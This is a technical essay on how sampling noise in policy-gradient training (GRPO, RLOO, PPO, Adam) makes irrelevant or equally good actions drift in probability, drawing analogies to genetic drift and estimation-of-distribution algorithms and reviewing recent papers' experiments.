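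A half-billion-parameter model trained with SignBalance averaged 36.6% over eight mathematics benchmarks, against 34.2% with GRPO. SignBalance did better on multiple-choice tests such as AQuA (35.4% against 29.5%) and worse on the open-answer MATH-500 (53.6% against 56.6%). With a three-billion-parameter model, the gap in averages shrank to one point. Wang and colleagues also report that GRPO's accuracy varied about three times as much between late checkpoints on multiple-choice tests as on open-answer ones, which would fit a noisier update. Some of that variation may come from how few questions the tests contain. Every reported SAT-Math score is a multiple of 1/64, so that test probably has only 64 questions, and the six-point gain on it amounts to four questions. These results don't measure how far irrelevant steps moved.

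### What the baseline changes

A baseline that ignores the action leaves its expected credit at zero, but it does set the size of the advantages, and with it the noise. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the variance for an irrelevant action is

Var(Δz) = α² · p(1 − p) / G · (average squared advantage)

If the task has pass rate s and the baseline is a fixed number b, the average squared advantage is s(1 − s) + (s − b)², which is smallest when b = s. On a task that the agent passes 90% of the time, this average is 0.9 with no baseline and 0.09 with a baseline of 0.9, so the baseline removes nine tenths of the variance of the update.

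Sources differ on which baseline is best. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the average return. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) proves that the variance-minimizing baseline is a weighted average of returns, in which each episode's weight is the squared length of its score function. The two baselines are equal for an irrelevant decision taken by itself, because the weights are independent of the returns. They differ for reading the error log, because the large score functions come from the episodes in which the agent read it, and 75% of those pass. This makes the weighted average 0.72, compared with a plain average of 0.5.

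In practice nobody knows s, and the trainer has to estimate it. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) objects that a small group gives a poor estimate and therefore noisy advantages. For an irrelevant action the cost is easy to work out. The leave-one-out mean in RLOO has a variance of s(1 − s)/(G − 1), which adds to the return's own variance of s(1 − s), and the total comes to

Var(Δz) = α² · p(1 − p) · s(1 − s) / (G − 1)

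Compared with a perfectly known average, this doubles the variance in a group of two but adds only 14% in a group of eight and 7% in a group of 16. For these actions, at least, the objection is serious only in the smallest groups.

For a backup probability of 10% and groups of eight, the typical change in the logit, in learning rates and counting groups with equal returns, is:

| Baseline | Pass rate 10% | Pass rate 50% | Pass rate 90% |
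|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.034 | 0.075 | 0.101 |
| Exact average return | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.032 |
| Leave-one-out mean (RLOO) | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.034 |
| Group mean and division (GRPO) | 0.080 | 0.106 | 0.080 |

GRPO's row is higher than RLOO's at every pass rate, partly because GRPO divides by a standard deviation below 1, which enlarges every advantage, including the useful ones. A smaller learning rate would offset this enlargement, but not the difference between columns. GRPO's noise falls off much less than RLOO's on very hard and very easy tasks, because the division most enlarges the advantages in groups with few passes or few failures. The skew does not depend on the division, since a lone pass in a group of eight has seven times the weight of each failure under either method.

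One odd entry is RLOO at a pass rate of 10%, where it is no less noisy than using no baseline. The leave-one-out baseline is slightly noisier than no baseline whenever the pass rate is below 1/G, because there is then almost nothing to subtract and estimating the baseline adds error. Both versions are correct on average. Han and Hu note more generally that subtracting the mean from the return and subtracting it from the score function give two unbiased estimates with different variances.

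For comparison with the noise in the table, reading the log, which earns real credit, gains an average of 0.025 learning rates per update under RLOO. The useless backup typically moves more than twice that amount with one group of eight at a pass rate of 50%, but less than a quarter of it when 100 prompts share the same logit.

Gong and colleagues derive the error of the whole RLOO gradient for B prompts with G episodes each, refining a decomposition from *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026):

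average squared error = c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG(G − 1))

Here c₁ measures how much the true gradient differs between prompts, c₂ is the noise that would remain if the trainer knew each prompt's average return, and c₃ mainly reflects the noise added by estimating that average. For the logit of an irrelevant decision, c₁ is zero because the true gradient is zero on every prompt. If the prompts have the same pass rate, c₂ and c₃ both equal p(1 − p) · s(1 − s), and the sum reduces to the RLOO formula divided by B.

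For a fixed total number of episodes, Gong and colleagues find that the best group size is 1 + √(c₃/c₁). For an irrelevant action, c₁ is zero and the formula has no finite value, so fewer, larger groups always reduce the noise. Once groups contain eight episodes, however, enlarging them further can remove at most an eighth of the variance. Useful actions usually help more on some prompts than on others, which makes c₁ positive and favours smaller groups spread over more prompts. A group size chosen to learn useful behaviour well therefore does not minimize the noise on useless behaviour, though the two aims conflict only mildly.

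### Sampled gradients in the model of wordings

The same arithmetic applies to choices with more than two options. Liang and colleagues apply it to their model of equally correct wordings, where exact gradients never create a preference. They replace the exact gradient with REINFORCE, using a single sampled token and no baseline, and start from a policy that has M equally likely wordings for each answer.

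If the sampled token is wrong, nothing changes. If it is right, the preference weights of that wording rise by (1 − 1/M) times the learning rate and the prompt vector x, and those of each other wording of the same answer fall by 1/M times the same amount. With six wordings, one gains 5/6 and five lose 1/6. Every wording is equally likely to be the one sampled, so the average change is zero. The average squared change, added up over all wordings, is

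η² · P · (1 − 1/M) · ‖x‖²

where η is the learning rate, P the probability of a correct answer and ‖x‖ the length of the prompt vector. This is the no-baseline variance from above, summed over M options that each have probability 1/M.

Averaging the update over K sampled tokens for the same prompt divides the squared change by K. With K = 1,024, the typical change is 32 times smaller than with one sample, but not zero. Liang and colleagues add that the change averages zero only while the wordings are equally common, and they no longer are after the first rewarded sample.

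They then ran their sequence of eight tasks with K set to 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024, at a learning rate of about 0.12, and compared each setting with exact gradients. As K grew, forgetting of earlier tasks moved closer to the exact-gradient result, both with few prompts and with many. The runs used equal numbers of prompts and updates but different amounts of computation, since K = 1,024 takes 1,024 times as many samples as K = 1. Forgetting is also an indirect measure, because a preference among wordings does no harm until it is strong enough to change an answer.

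## How the noise adds up over training

The expected change in an irrelevant action's logit is zero at every update, whatever the earlier updates did, so the logit takes a random walk over training. The steps are uncorrelated, so their variances add, even though the size of each step depends on the current probability and the steps are therefore not independent. After N updates, the variance is about N times that of one update, so the standard deviation grows with √N.

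Take the backup again, with a probability of 10%, groups of eight with mixed results, and a learning rate of 0.1 acting directly on the logit. One GRPO update has a variance of

α² · p(1 − p) / G = 0.01 × 0.09 / 8 = 0.00011

which is a typical step of 0.011. After 1,000 updates, the variance is 0.11 and the spread 0.34. A run that ends one standard deviation above the start has a backup probability of 13%, and one that ends the same distance below has 7%. About one run in twenty ends above 18% or below 5%. If 100 prompts share the logit, the spread is ten times smaller, and one standard deviation only takes the probability to 9.7% or 10.3%.

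A useful action's logit also has this noise, but its mean change over N updates grows in proportion to N, while the noise grows in proportion to √N. With RLOO and a pass rate of 50%, the logit for reading the error log gains 0.025 times the learning rate per update, against noise of about 0.057 times the learning rate. The total gain exceeds the noise after about five updates. A less useful action, which the agent takes 10% of the time and which lifts the pass rate only one percentage point above the average, gains 0.001 times the learning rate per update. Its gain takes about 3,200 updates to exceed the noise, or 32 if 100 prompts share the logit. Until then, the action's probability is poor evidence of whether it helps.

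### The small rise in a rare action's average

The logit's mean stays where it started, but the probability's mean does not, because the softmax function is curved. For a small change Δz in the logit,

Δp ≈ p(1 − p) · Δz + ½ · p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) · (Δz)²

The first term averages zero. The second is positive for any action with a probability below 50%, since a square cannot be negative. The second term's average is ½ · p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) times the variance of the logit. For the backup after 1,000 updates, this is 0.036 × 0.11 = 0.004, so its average probability over many runs rises from 10% to 10.4%. The one-standard-deviation endpoints, 13.4% and 7.4%, also average 10.4%.

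Any other useless action with the same probability would show the same rise, so this rise is not credit for affecting the outcome. It is also much smaller than the spread between runs. Common actions become less likely by a matching amount, because the probabilities must add up to one.

### Random walks that slow down and random walks that stop

The next question is what happens when the walk brings a probability close to 0 or 1. The answer depends on the update rule.

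With the plain softmax gradient used so far, the typical step in the logit is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). The resulting step in probability is the logit step multiplied by p(1 − p). A rare action's probability therefore changes very little, both because the agent seldom samples the action and because a given change in its logit hardly changes its probability.

Natural-gradient methods remove the second effect. They divide the logit's step by p(1 − p), which measures how strongly the logit affects the policy's choices. The probability then moves by the amount the logit would have moved without this division, and the variance of one step in probability is α² · p(1 − p) / G. In the table below, the natural-gradient rule has a learning rate of 0.009 so that both rules take equal steps at a probability of 10%.

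| Current probability | Typical step, plain softmax gradient | Typical step, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.44 points | 0.16 points |
| 10% | 0.095 points | 0.095 points |
| 1% | 0.0035 points | 0.032 points |
| 0.1% | 0.0001 points | 0.010 points |

When an action has a probability of 0.1%, a natural-gradient step typically changes that probability by a tenth of its value, so a few unlucky samples can eliminate the action. A plain softmax step changes it by about a thousandth of its value.

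The natural-gradient rule matches a standard model in population genetics, the Wright–Fisher process. In a population of N individuals, each member of the next generation copies a randomly chosen member of the current one. If a variant has no effect on survival, its share p stays the same on average, but the change in each generation has variance p(1 − p)/N. Eventually every individual has the variant or none does, and the share can no longer change. Geneticists call this process genetic drift. Under natural-gradient GRPO, the change in an action's probability at each step has the same mean and variance, with N = G/α², which is about 100,000 in the example.

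The chance of each ending follows from the mean. The average share remains p forever, but in the end every run is at 0 or 1, so a fraction p of the runs must be at 1. A backup that starts at 10% therefore takes over completely in 10% of runs and disappears in 90%. For large N, the mean time until one or the other happens is

2N · (−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p))

From 10%, this is 0.65N, or about 64,000 updates in the example. From 50%, it is 1.39N.

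The same process appears when a model trains on its own output. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) analyses simple word-frequency models that repeatedly learn from their own generated text. When each generation of text completely replaces the last, single-word frequencies follow the Wright–Fisher process exactly. A rare word's expected frequency stays the same from one generation to the next, but if a generation happens not to contain the word, it never reappears.

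Lock-in is slower and less final under the plain softmax gradient than under the natural gradient, but it favours the rare action more often. Under the plain gradient, an irrelevant action never disappears completely. Its logit keeps wandering for as long as training continues, so the action can always come back, although its probability spends longer and longer near 0 or 1. In small-step calculations for a backup action that starts at 10%, the probability reaches 99% before 1% in 26% of runs, because the mean of the logit stays fixed. Reaching either level takes about 170,000 updates on average. With the natural gradient, the figures are 9% of runs and about 53,000 updates.

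*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) also compares GRPO's sampling noise to genetic drift. The paper adds noise to the probabilities in the Wright–Fisher form, with a typical size proportional to 1/√G. This form matches natural-gradient steps, but the paper uses the plain softmax gradient for GRPO's mean change, which would require the extra factor p(1 − p) in the noise as well. The paper also shows that a small update with a penalty on distance from the current policy is approximately a natural-gradient step. A large network follows neither the natural-gradient rule nor the plain softmax rule exactly, because its logits share weights.

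These times are long compared with some real training runs. The language-model experiments in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) run for about 310 updates, with two passes over 10,000 problems and 64 prompts per update. The step sizes aren't comparable with the example's, but a run of that length at the example's settings would shift an irrelevant action's probability without locking it in.

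### Neutral bits in evolutionary algorithms

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in estimation-of-distribution algorithms, which search for a good string of bits. For each position, such an algorithm stores the probability of a 1. It samples strings, scores them, and moves each probability towards the bits in the better strings. A neutral bit has no effect on the score, but its probability still moves because the algorithm chooses strings for their other bits.

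In *Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in EDAs*, Doerr and Zheng (2019) prove bounds on how long a neutral bit's probability takes to drift from one half to 0 or 1. In the compact genetic algorithm, which compares two strings and shifts each probability by 1/K where they differ, the expected time grows as K². In the univariate marginal distribution algorithm, which replaces each probability with the average over the μ best strings, it grows as μ. Population-based incremental learning moves each probability only a fraction ρ of the way to that average, and the time until the probability is so close to 0 or 1 that the algorithm keeps sampling the same value grows as μ/ρ². The upper and lower bounds differ only by a constant factor.

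Doerr and Zheng also give the variance of one step for each algorithm, and matching it to the Wright–Fisher process gives the constants in the lock-in times. The compact genetic algorithm behaves like a Wright–Fisher population of size K²/2, so its neutral bits take about 0.69K² comparisons to lock in. Their bound on early drift implies that, with K = 1,000, a neutral bit's frequency has at least a 91% chance of staying between 25% and 75% for the first 10,000 comparisons.

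These algorithms are very close to policy-gradient training. When two episodes have different returns, GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1, and the change is

(α/2) · (choice in the better episode − choice in the worse one)

This is the compact genetic algorithm's update with 1/K = α/2, except that GRPO applies it to the logit and the genetic algorithm applies it to the probability. The compact genetic algorithm is therefore natural-gradient GRPO with groups of two, except in how it handles ties. GRPO makes no update when the returns are equal, but the version of the compact genetic algorithm that Doerr and Zheng analyse still does.

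The correspondence extends to larger groups. Doerr and Dufay (2022), in *General Univariate Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms*, write all these algorithms as one rule, in which the new probability is a weighted sum of the old one and the sampled bits. The weights γᵢ on the samples depend on how the strings rank. For a neutral bit, they prove that each step multiplies the average of p(1 − p) by exactly 1 − Σγᵢ², as long as no step would carry p past 0 or 1. In natural-gradient GRPO, γᵢ is αAᵢ/G, and the sum of squares is α²/G for every group with mixed results, so the average of p(1 − p) halves every 0.69 · G/α² updates.

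The time bounds do not carry over to plain softmax training, because its steps shrink much faster as probabilities approach 0 or 1. The algorithms also store every probability separately, while a language model computes its probabilities from shared weights. However, a choice can still become nearly certain in softmax training without affecting the score.

Chance can also push a bit that does matter towards the wrong value, at least for a time. *Faster Optimization Through Genetic Drift* (Florescu, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of step. In a signal step, the bit determines which of two strings scores higher. In a random-walk step, the strings differ in that bit, but other bits determine which scores higher. When the score is the number of 1s in a string of n bits, only about one step in √n is a signal step early in the search. If K is much smaller than √n · log n,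 the probabilities for some bits move to the wrong extreme. They recover later because the algorithm keeps every probability slightly away from 0 and 1, so it still samples the better value.

Avoiding such mistakes altogether can be slow. Florescu and colleagues also study a harder problem, in which the importance of the bits changes at random before each comparison and only one bit at a time gets a signal step. Step sizes small enough to prevent substantial drift need more than the order of n² comparisons. With larger steps, training makes many early errors but finds the solution in time that grows only slightly faster than n. The signal eventually corrects the errors in useful bits, but neutral bits have no signal, so their errors are permanent unless chance reverses them.

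### Equally good options that compete with worse ones

When a decision doesn't affect the outcome, all its options are equally good. But many real decisions have several good options and some bad ones. In those decisions, if one good option becomes more likely than the others by chance, the plain softmax gradient then widens its lead on average.

Suppose a model gives one right answer with probability 0.3, another right answer with probability 0.2, and a wrong answer with probability 0.5. The average return is 0.5. The formula for expected credit, gᵢ = pᵢ · (Q(i) − average return), gives these changes in the logits, in learning rates:

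- commoner right answer: 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.15
- rarer right answer: 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.10
- wrong answer: 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.25

Both right answers gain on the wrong one, but the commoner one gains more, although they earn the same reward. The difference between their logits grows by 0.05 learning rates per update, and as the commoner answer pulls ahead, it continues to gain more than the other. With small exact steps, e^(−z₁) − e^(−z₂) stays constant, where z₁ and z₂ are the logits of the two right answers. This determines the whole path:

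| Pass rate | Commoner right answer | Rarer right answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 62% | 28% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 82% | 17% | 4.8 |
| 99.9% | 93% | 7% | 12.8 |

GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how fast the policy moves but not the path it takes, at least in large groups. If the two right answers start exactly equal, exact gradients keep them equal, as in the model of wordings that Liang and colleagues studied. Sampling noise soon gives one of them a lead at random. From then on its expected credit is higher, so the lead grows mostly through the mean change.

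The effect depends on there being a wrong answer. If all three options passed half the time, every gᵢ would be zero regardless of the probabilities, and a lead would be as likely to shrink as to grow. The effect is reversed among wrong answers. If two wrong answers have probabilities 0.3 and 0.2 and a right answer has 0.5, the wrong answers' expected changes are −0.15 and −0.10, so the more common one loses its lead.

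The amplification also depends on whether the model makes the choice in one step. Suppose it first chooses a right or a wrong answer, at 50% each, and then picks between two wordings of the right answer, at 60% and 40%. The overall probabilities are again 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. But the choice of wording now has its own softmax, and both options are certain to pass, so its expected credit is zero and the lead does not grow on average. Theories that treat every complete response as a separate option in a single choice leave this out and can overstate the amplification.

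Whether the choice to save a backup is neutral depends on the agent's other options. If its only possible first actions are to save a copy or to start work, the choice is neutral. If it sometimes begins by deleting a file that it needs, the more common of the two harmless first actions becomes even more common relative to the other until the deletion has almost disappeared.

### Three accounts of lost diversity

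Three papers from 2026 use these ideas to explain why reinforcement learning often leaves a language model with fewer ways of solving a problem. Their conclusions differ on whether training favours one right answer over another.

Rad and colleagues group responses into "reasoning modes", treat each mode as one option, and follow the average plain softmax update. They find that the right mode that is most common at the start ends up with all the probability, while the wrong modes become more equal as they decline. They also allow for scoring errors, defining J as the rate at which right answers pass minus the rate at which wrong ones do. When J = 0, right and wrong answers pass equally often, so the choice of option doesn't affect the expected score and the average update is zero.

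*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves a related result for REINFORCE and GRPO with sampled updates. If there are several equally good options and one bad one, the learning rate is small enough, and there is no penalty for leaving the original policy, training ends with a single option with probability 1.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, conclude instead that GRPO is neutral among right answers. Their model uses natural-gradient steps, which multiply the probabilities of all right answers by the same factor. In the example above, the ratio would stay at 1.5 unless sampling noise changed it. They prove that for small steps this noise takes the Wright–Fisher form. The two papers reach different conclusions because they describe different update rules.

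According to the paper's theorem on the loss of diversity, GRPO drifts until it settles on a small set of correct answers. But in the supporting proof about noise, every probability stays above a fixed minimum, which rules out a complete loss of diversity. As the paper notes, true fixation occurs only as that minimum goes to zero.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar pattern in training that penalizes moving away from the original model. If training accounts for every correct response, each one gains probability in proportion to what it already had, so their ratios stay the same. With a limited sample, a response that was more common at the start is more likely to gain probability at all, because it is more likely to be sampled.

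Lochab and colleagues return to the plain gradient and write the expected change in the log of the ratio between two right answers as

η · A⁺ · K · (π₁ − π₂)

where η is the learning rate, K the group size, A⁺ the advantage of a passing episode, and π₁ and π₂ the two probabilities. They conclude that the gap widens ever faster. This treats A⁺ as a constant, but in a large group it is 1 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.33 at 90% and 0.10 at 99%. The amplification therefore weakens as wrong answers disappear, and when none are left, the advantages are zero.

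The experiments test only parts of these theories. Rad and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on Python problems and corrupted the rewards by varying amounts. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. This supports their account of the pass rate, but we can't tell from accuracy whether one correct solution displaced the others.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar simulated 12 possible responses, eight of them right, with five random seeds. They counted a run as collapsed when one response had at least 75% of the probability and one group of similar responses had at least 90%. With batches of 16, the median run collapsed after about 4,700 steps. With batches of 64, none had collapsed by step 5,000. This is consistent with the Wright–Fisher process, which predicts collapse at about 19,000 steps for the larger batch, but it doesn't confirm that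 collapse time is proportional to batch size. The natural-gradient rule they give for GRPO in the simulation contains no sampled quantity, so the noise presumably came from their second version, which samples groups and updates logits. That version uses the plain softmax gradient, so amplification may also have contributed to the collapse.

The simulation by Lochab and colleagues better separates chance from amplification. It has 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, and each run lasts 300 steps. When the correct outputs started with equal probability, one became dominant in all five runs. One output won three of the runs, and the other two won one each. When they started with 41%, 32% and 27% of the probability on correct outputs, the most likely one won all five runs. Under neutral drift, an output with a 41% share would win all five only about 1% of the time, so the result is good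 evidence of amplification in this small model.

For full language models, Lochab and colleagues compare GRPO with their own method, UCPO, which adds a penalty for uneven probabilities among right answers. They report Pass@1, the share of problems solved in one attempt, and Pass@64, the share solved at least once in 64 attempts. The averages over five mathematics benchmarks are:

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO |
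|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

Solutions also became more varied with UCPO. On average, 21.5% of the equations in a correct solution did not appear in the model's other correct solutions, compared with 18.2% with GRPO. The largest score gain, ten points on the AIME 2024 competition, amounts to only three of the test's 30 problems. The penalty seems to preserve alternative solutions, but it would do so whether they were disappearing through neutral drift or through amplification, so these results don't show which was the cause.

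### Baselines and actions the agent skips

A baseline doesn't change any action's expected credit, but it determines whether an action becomes more or less likely when the agent doesn't take it. Suppose every episode passes, so the return is always 1. Without a baseline, the advantage is +1, and each update makes the chosen action more likely and the skipped one less likely. With a baseline of 2, the advantage is −1 and the effect is reversed. With a baseline of 1, the advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. The first two cases have the same variance per update and a mean change of zero, but without a baseline the policy tends to repeat its earlier actions, while with a baseline of 2 it tends to return to actions it has neglected.

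Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call the repeating kind of update "committal" in *Beyond Variance Reduction*. With natural-gradient steps, it can make an action disappear for good. Take a learning rate of 0.1, one episode per update and no baseline. Each episode without a backup then multiplies the backup's probability by 0.9. Starting from 10%, the chance that the agent never saves another backup, however long training lasts, is

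(1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.09) × (1 − 0.081) × … = 36%

Under the plain softmax gradient, a skipped action's probability falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/t after t updates. At that rate, the agent is certain to try the action again eventually.

Options that differ in value can also disappear this way. Chung and colleagues constructed a three-option problem in which natural-gradient training can settle on a worse option even with the baseline that minimizes variance. Training with a different, higher-variance baseline reaches the best option with certainty. Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* that using the average return as the baseline keeps the best option's probability from vanishing under natural-gradient steps. The variance is unbounded with or without that baseline, so they attribute the benefit to less aggressive updates.

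Group baselines avoid the steady loss in the backup example. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the backup's logit doesn't change when no episode in the group begins with a backup. A first action therefore doesn't lose probability merely because no episode in the group begins with it, though it can still drift down through groups in which at least one does.

### Why Adam moves noisy weights as far as informative ones

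The calculations so far multiply each gradient by a fixed learning rate. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a close variant, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Adam keeps a running average of the weight's gradient and another of its squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. This removes the gradient's scale, so if one weight's gradients are always a thousand times smaller than another's but otherwise follow the same pattern, both weights move equally far.

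For a weight that receives only noise, the divisor settles near the typical size of that noise. After N updates, the weight has moved about α√N, however weak the noise was. For a weight whose gradient has mean μ and noise s, the mean contributes

α · N · μ / √(μ² + s²)

At a learning rate of one in a million, 1,000 updates of pure noise move a weight by about 0.00003. A weight whose mean gradient is a thirtieth of its noise also gets about 0.00003 of useful movement from those updates, while a weight with a steady gradient moves 0.001. Informative weights eventually move farther than noise alone would take them, because useful movement grows in proportion to the number of updates and noise grows only with its square root. A weak signal still takes many updates to exceed the noise.

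Adam also changes the effect of a larger group. With a fixed learning rate, going from groups of eight to groups of 64 reduces the noise to about a third. With Adam, the divisor shrinks by the same factor, so a weight that receives only noise moves as far as before. Weights with weak informative gradients move up to 2.8 times as far, because those gradients are now larger relative to their noise. The larger group still improves the balance between signal and noise, but by speeding up useful learning rather than slowing the drift.

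The plain gradient shrinks as an action becomes rare, which slows the drift near probabilities of 0 and 1. If a decision had its own logit, Adam would also weaken this effect by scaling the gradient back up. Adam's average of squared gradients typically covers about the last thousand updates, so after a long period of near-zero gradients, even one isolated sample could move the logit by about 30 learning rates in total.

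In a real network, a weight affects many decisions, and Adam's divisor for that weight depends on the gradients from all of them. When useful gradients dominate, Adam scales down the noise from irrelevant decisions along with them. The full effect applies only to weights that mainly affect irrelevant decisions. Adam also adds a small constant to the divisor, which limits how much it can magnify the smallest gradients.

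## How the noise grows with episode length

The noise in an irrelevant action's logit has a variance of α² · p(1 − p) / G, which depends on the group size G but not on the episode length T. This is consistent with papers on training agents that report noisier gradients in longer episodes, because those papers measure the whole gradient, to which every action contributes. Length affects the noise in a single action's logit only if the return is a sum of many rewards or if the actions share weights. A longer episode also contains more irrelevant choices, so the largest chance movement among them is larger.

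### The whole gradient

For one episode, the gradient estimate is R · (e₁ + … + e_T), where eₜ is the score function of action t, a vector with one number per weight. The squared length of this sum expands into T squared lengths plus a product for each pair of actions. Each product averages zero, because the earlier action's score function is already fixed when the agent takes the later action, and the later one averages zero after any history. If no score function has an average squared length above C, then

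average of ‖e₁ + … + e_T‖² ≤ C · T

Multiplying by a final score between 0 and 1 cannot make the sum longer, so the variance of the gradient is also at most C · T. Wei and colleagues state this as a proposition. If the agent instead earns a reward of up to r at every step, the return can reach T · r, and squaring it adds two more factors of T:

variance ≤ C · r² · T³

Cubic growth is a worst case. If the trainer subtracts the average return and the rewards vary independently, the return's variance grows with T and the gradient's variance with about T². If one early success raises all later rewards, the gradient's variance still grows with T³. *Ranking Policy Gradient* (2019) gives a looser bound that grows with T² for a fixed maximum return. That bound allows for all the score functions pointing in the same direction, which on average they do not.

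The effect of noise on learning depends on its size relative to the mean gradient. The noise scale is the variance of the gradient estimate divided by the squared length of its mean, and the proposition bounds it by C · T / ‖g‖² − 1, where g is the true gradient. The bound grows linearly with T if g does not shrink as episodes get longer, and faster if it does.

Wei and colleagues measured the noise scale in two simulated control tasks. In Pendulum, the agent swings up a pole with one motor, and in HalfCheetah, it controls six joints of a running figure. They added up each episode's rewards, rescaled the total to lie between 0 and 1, and gave it only at the end. They estimated the true gradient from about two million episodes and compared it with the gradient GRPO computes from small groups without dividing by the standard deviation. The last column below, calculated from the noise scale,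 gives the noise's share of the average squared length of an update.

| Task | Steps | Noise scale | Noise share, 1,024 episodes per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | 13 | 1% |
| Pendulum | 25 | 447 | 30% |
| Pendulum | 200 | 533 | 34% |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 144 | 12% |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 1,949 | 66% |
| HalfCheetah | 200 | 4,032 | 80% |

Episodes 40 times as long had a noise scale 41 times as large in Pendulum and 28 times as large in HalfCheetah. The data don't support a linear relationship, because in both tasks the noise scale rose much faster per added step between 5 and 25 steps than between 25 and 200. The Pendulum comparison also mixes policies trained with different batch sizes (16, 64 and 1,024 episodes), because at the shorter lengths, runs with large batches stopped improving too soon to measure.

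The variance follows the theory more closely than the noise scale does. Without a baseline, the variance rose about 42-fold in HalfCheetah between 5 and 200 steps, according to the reported ratios. The noise scale rose less because the magnitude of the true gradient also increased.

### When GRPO catches up with a critic

A larger batch reduces the noise, so longer episodes should need larger batches. Wei and colleagues tested this in more than 1,200 training runs comparing GRPO with PPO. PPO's critic reduces noise, but its prediction errors can bias the gradient, and a larger batch does not correct that bias. The researchers varied how much PPO relied on the critic. At the first step of a long episode, the actual return had almost no weight under heavy reliance, 14% under medium and 51% under light.

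The table shows the smallest batch size, in episodes per update, at which GRPO was ahead of or level with PPO and stayed that way at every larger size tested. A method counts as ahead if it leads by more than two standard errors.

| Task | PPO, heavy reliance | PPO, medium reliance | PPO, light reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 steps | ahead from 4 | ahead from 4 | ahead from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 steps | ahead from 256 | ahead from 1,024 | ahead from 1,024 |
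| Pendulum, 200 steps | ahead from 65,536 | level from 65,536 | level from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 steps | ahead from 16 | ahead from 16 | ahead from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 steps | ahead from 4,096 | level from 16,384 | PPO still ahead |
| HalfCheetah, 200 steps | level from 256 | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |
| Mathematics, one response | ahead from 1,024 | level from 1,024 | level from 256 |
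| Command-line agent | not tested | level from 2,048 | level from 2,048 |

GRPO generally needed larger batches to overtake PPO as episodes got longer, but the required batch size did not grow in proportion to GRPO's noise scale. In Pendulum, the batch size at which GRPO overtook the PPO variant that relies heavily on its critic grew 16,384-fold, while the noise scale grew 41-fold. The required batch size also depends on PPO's noise and on how much the critic's errors change the gradient's direction. If they change it only slightly, GRPO gains little from a larger batch and may need a very large one to overtake PPO.

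The language-model results fit the same pattern but don't isolate the effect of episode length. The mathematics runs trained a 3-billion-parameter model on single responses, while the agent runs trained a different 4-billion-parameter model on tasks of up to 64 turns. PPO led by as much as 5.9 percentage points on the agents' test average with batches of 128 and 512 episodes. With batches of 2,048, the methods were within 0.6 points of each other. Each agent setting had only one training run, so the standard errors don't include variation between runs.

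The critic saved computation only with small batches. PPO with 128 episodes per update matched GRPO with 512 while using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 episodes, GRPO reached the same scores as PPO with 18–29% less computation.

### Length in language models

Direct measurements on language models disagree. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) sampled 128 responses to one mathematics question from a 7-billion-parameter model and computed each response's gradient for some of the weights in the last layer. The squared distance from the average gradient grew in proportion to response length. Their derivation ignores the covariance between tokens.

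*The Optimal Token Baseline* reports the opposite trend among responses to the same prompt. Longer responses had less total gradient energy, which is the sum of squared score-function norms. Across a batch, responses of equal length differed widely in this energy. These figures are estimates from token probabilities, whereas He and colleagues computed actual gradients.

The two findings may differ because tokens contribute unequally. For a token with probabilities π over the vocabulary, the estimate averages 1 − Σπ². An even choice between two tokens contributes 0.5, while a choice made with 99% confidence contributes 0.02. One even choice therefore adds as much noise as 25 nearly certain ones, and a long response full of predictable text can be less noisy than a short one with several uncertain choices. Counting the uncertain choices would be a better measure of length than counting every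 token.

*Agentic ESOpt* (Zheng, Chen et al., 2026) uses the growth in noise to argue for a different training method. The method adds one random change to all the weights for each episode and keeps more of the changes that score well, so its estimate contains no sum over actions. The size of the random change depends on the number of weights. On Sudoku puzzles with 5 or 10 blank cells, the method did about as well as reinforcement learning. With 15 blanks, its solve rate was 12.5 percentage points higher than that of the best GRPO run. The test had only 32 puzzles at each size, so the gap is four puzzles, which is weak evidence that the advantage grows with episode length.

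### The noise on one early action

Suppose the choice to save a backup has its own logit, which shares no weights with other decisions. The score functions of the other T − 1 actions then add noise to the gradient only through other logits. With a pass-or-fail reward, the gradient for the backup logit is equally noisy whether the backup comes before a task of 5 steps or 500, provided the pass rates are equal.

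*From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an early action's return depends on every action the agent samples later, since one mistake can turn a success into a failure. The paper states that the variance can grow exponentially with episode length. The variance of a pass-or-fail score cannot grow this way, because it equals s(1 − s) for a pass rate s and never exceeds 1/4.

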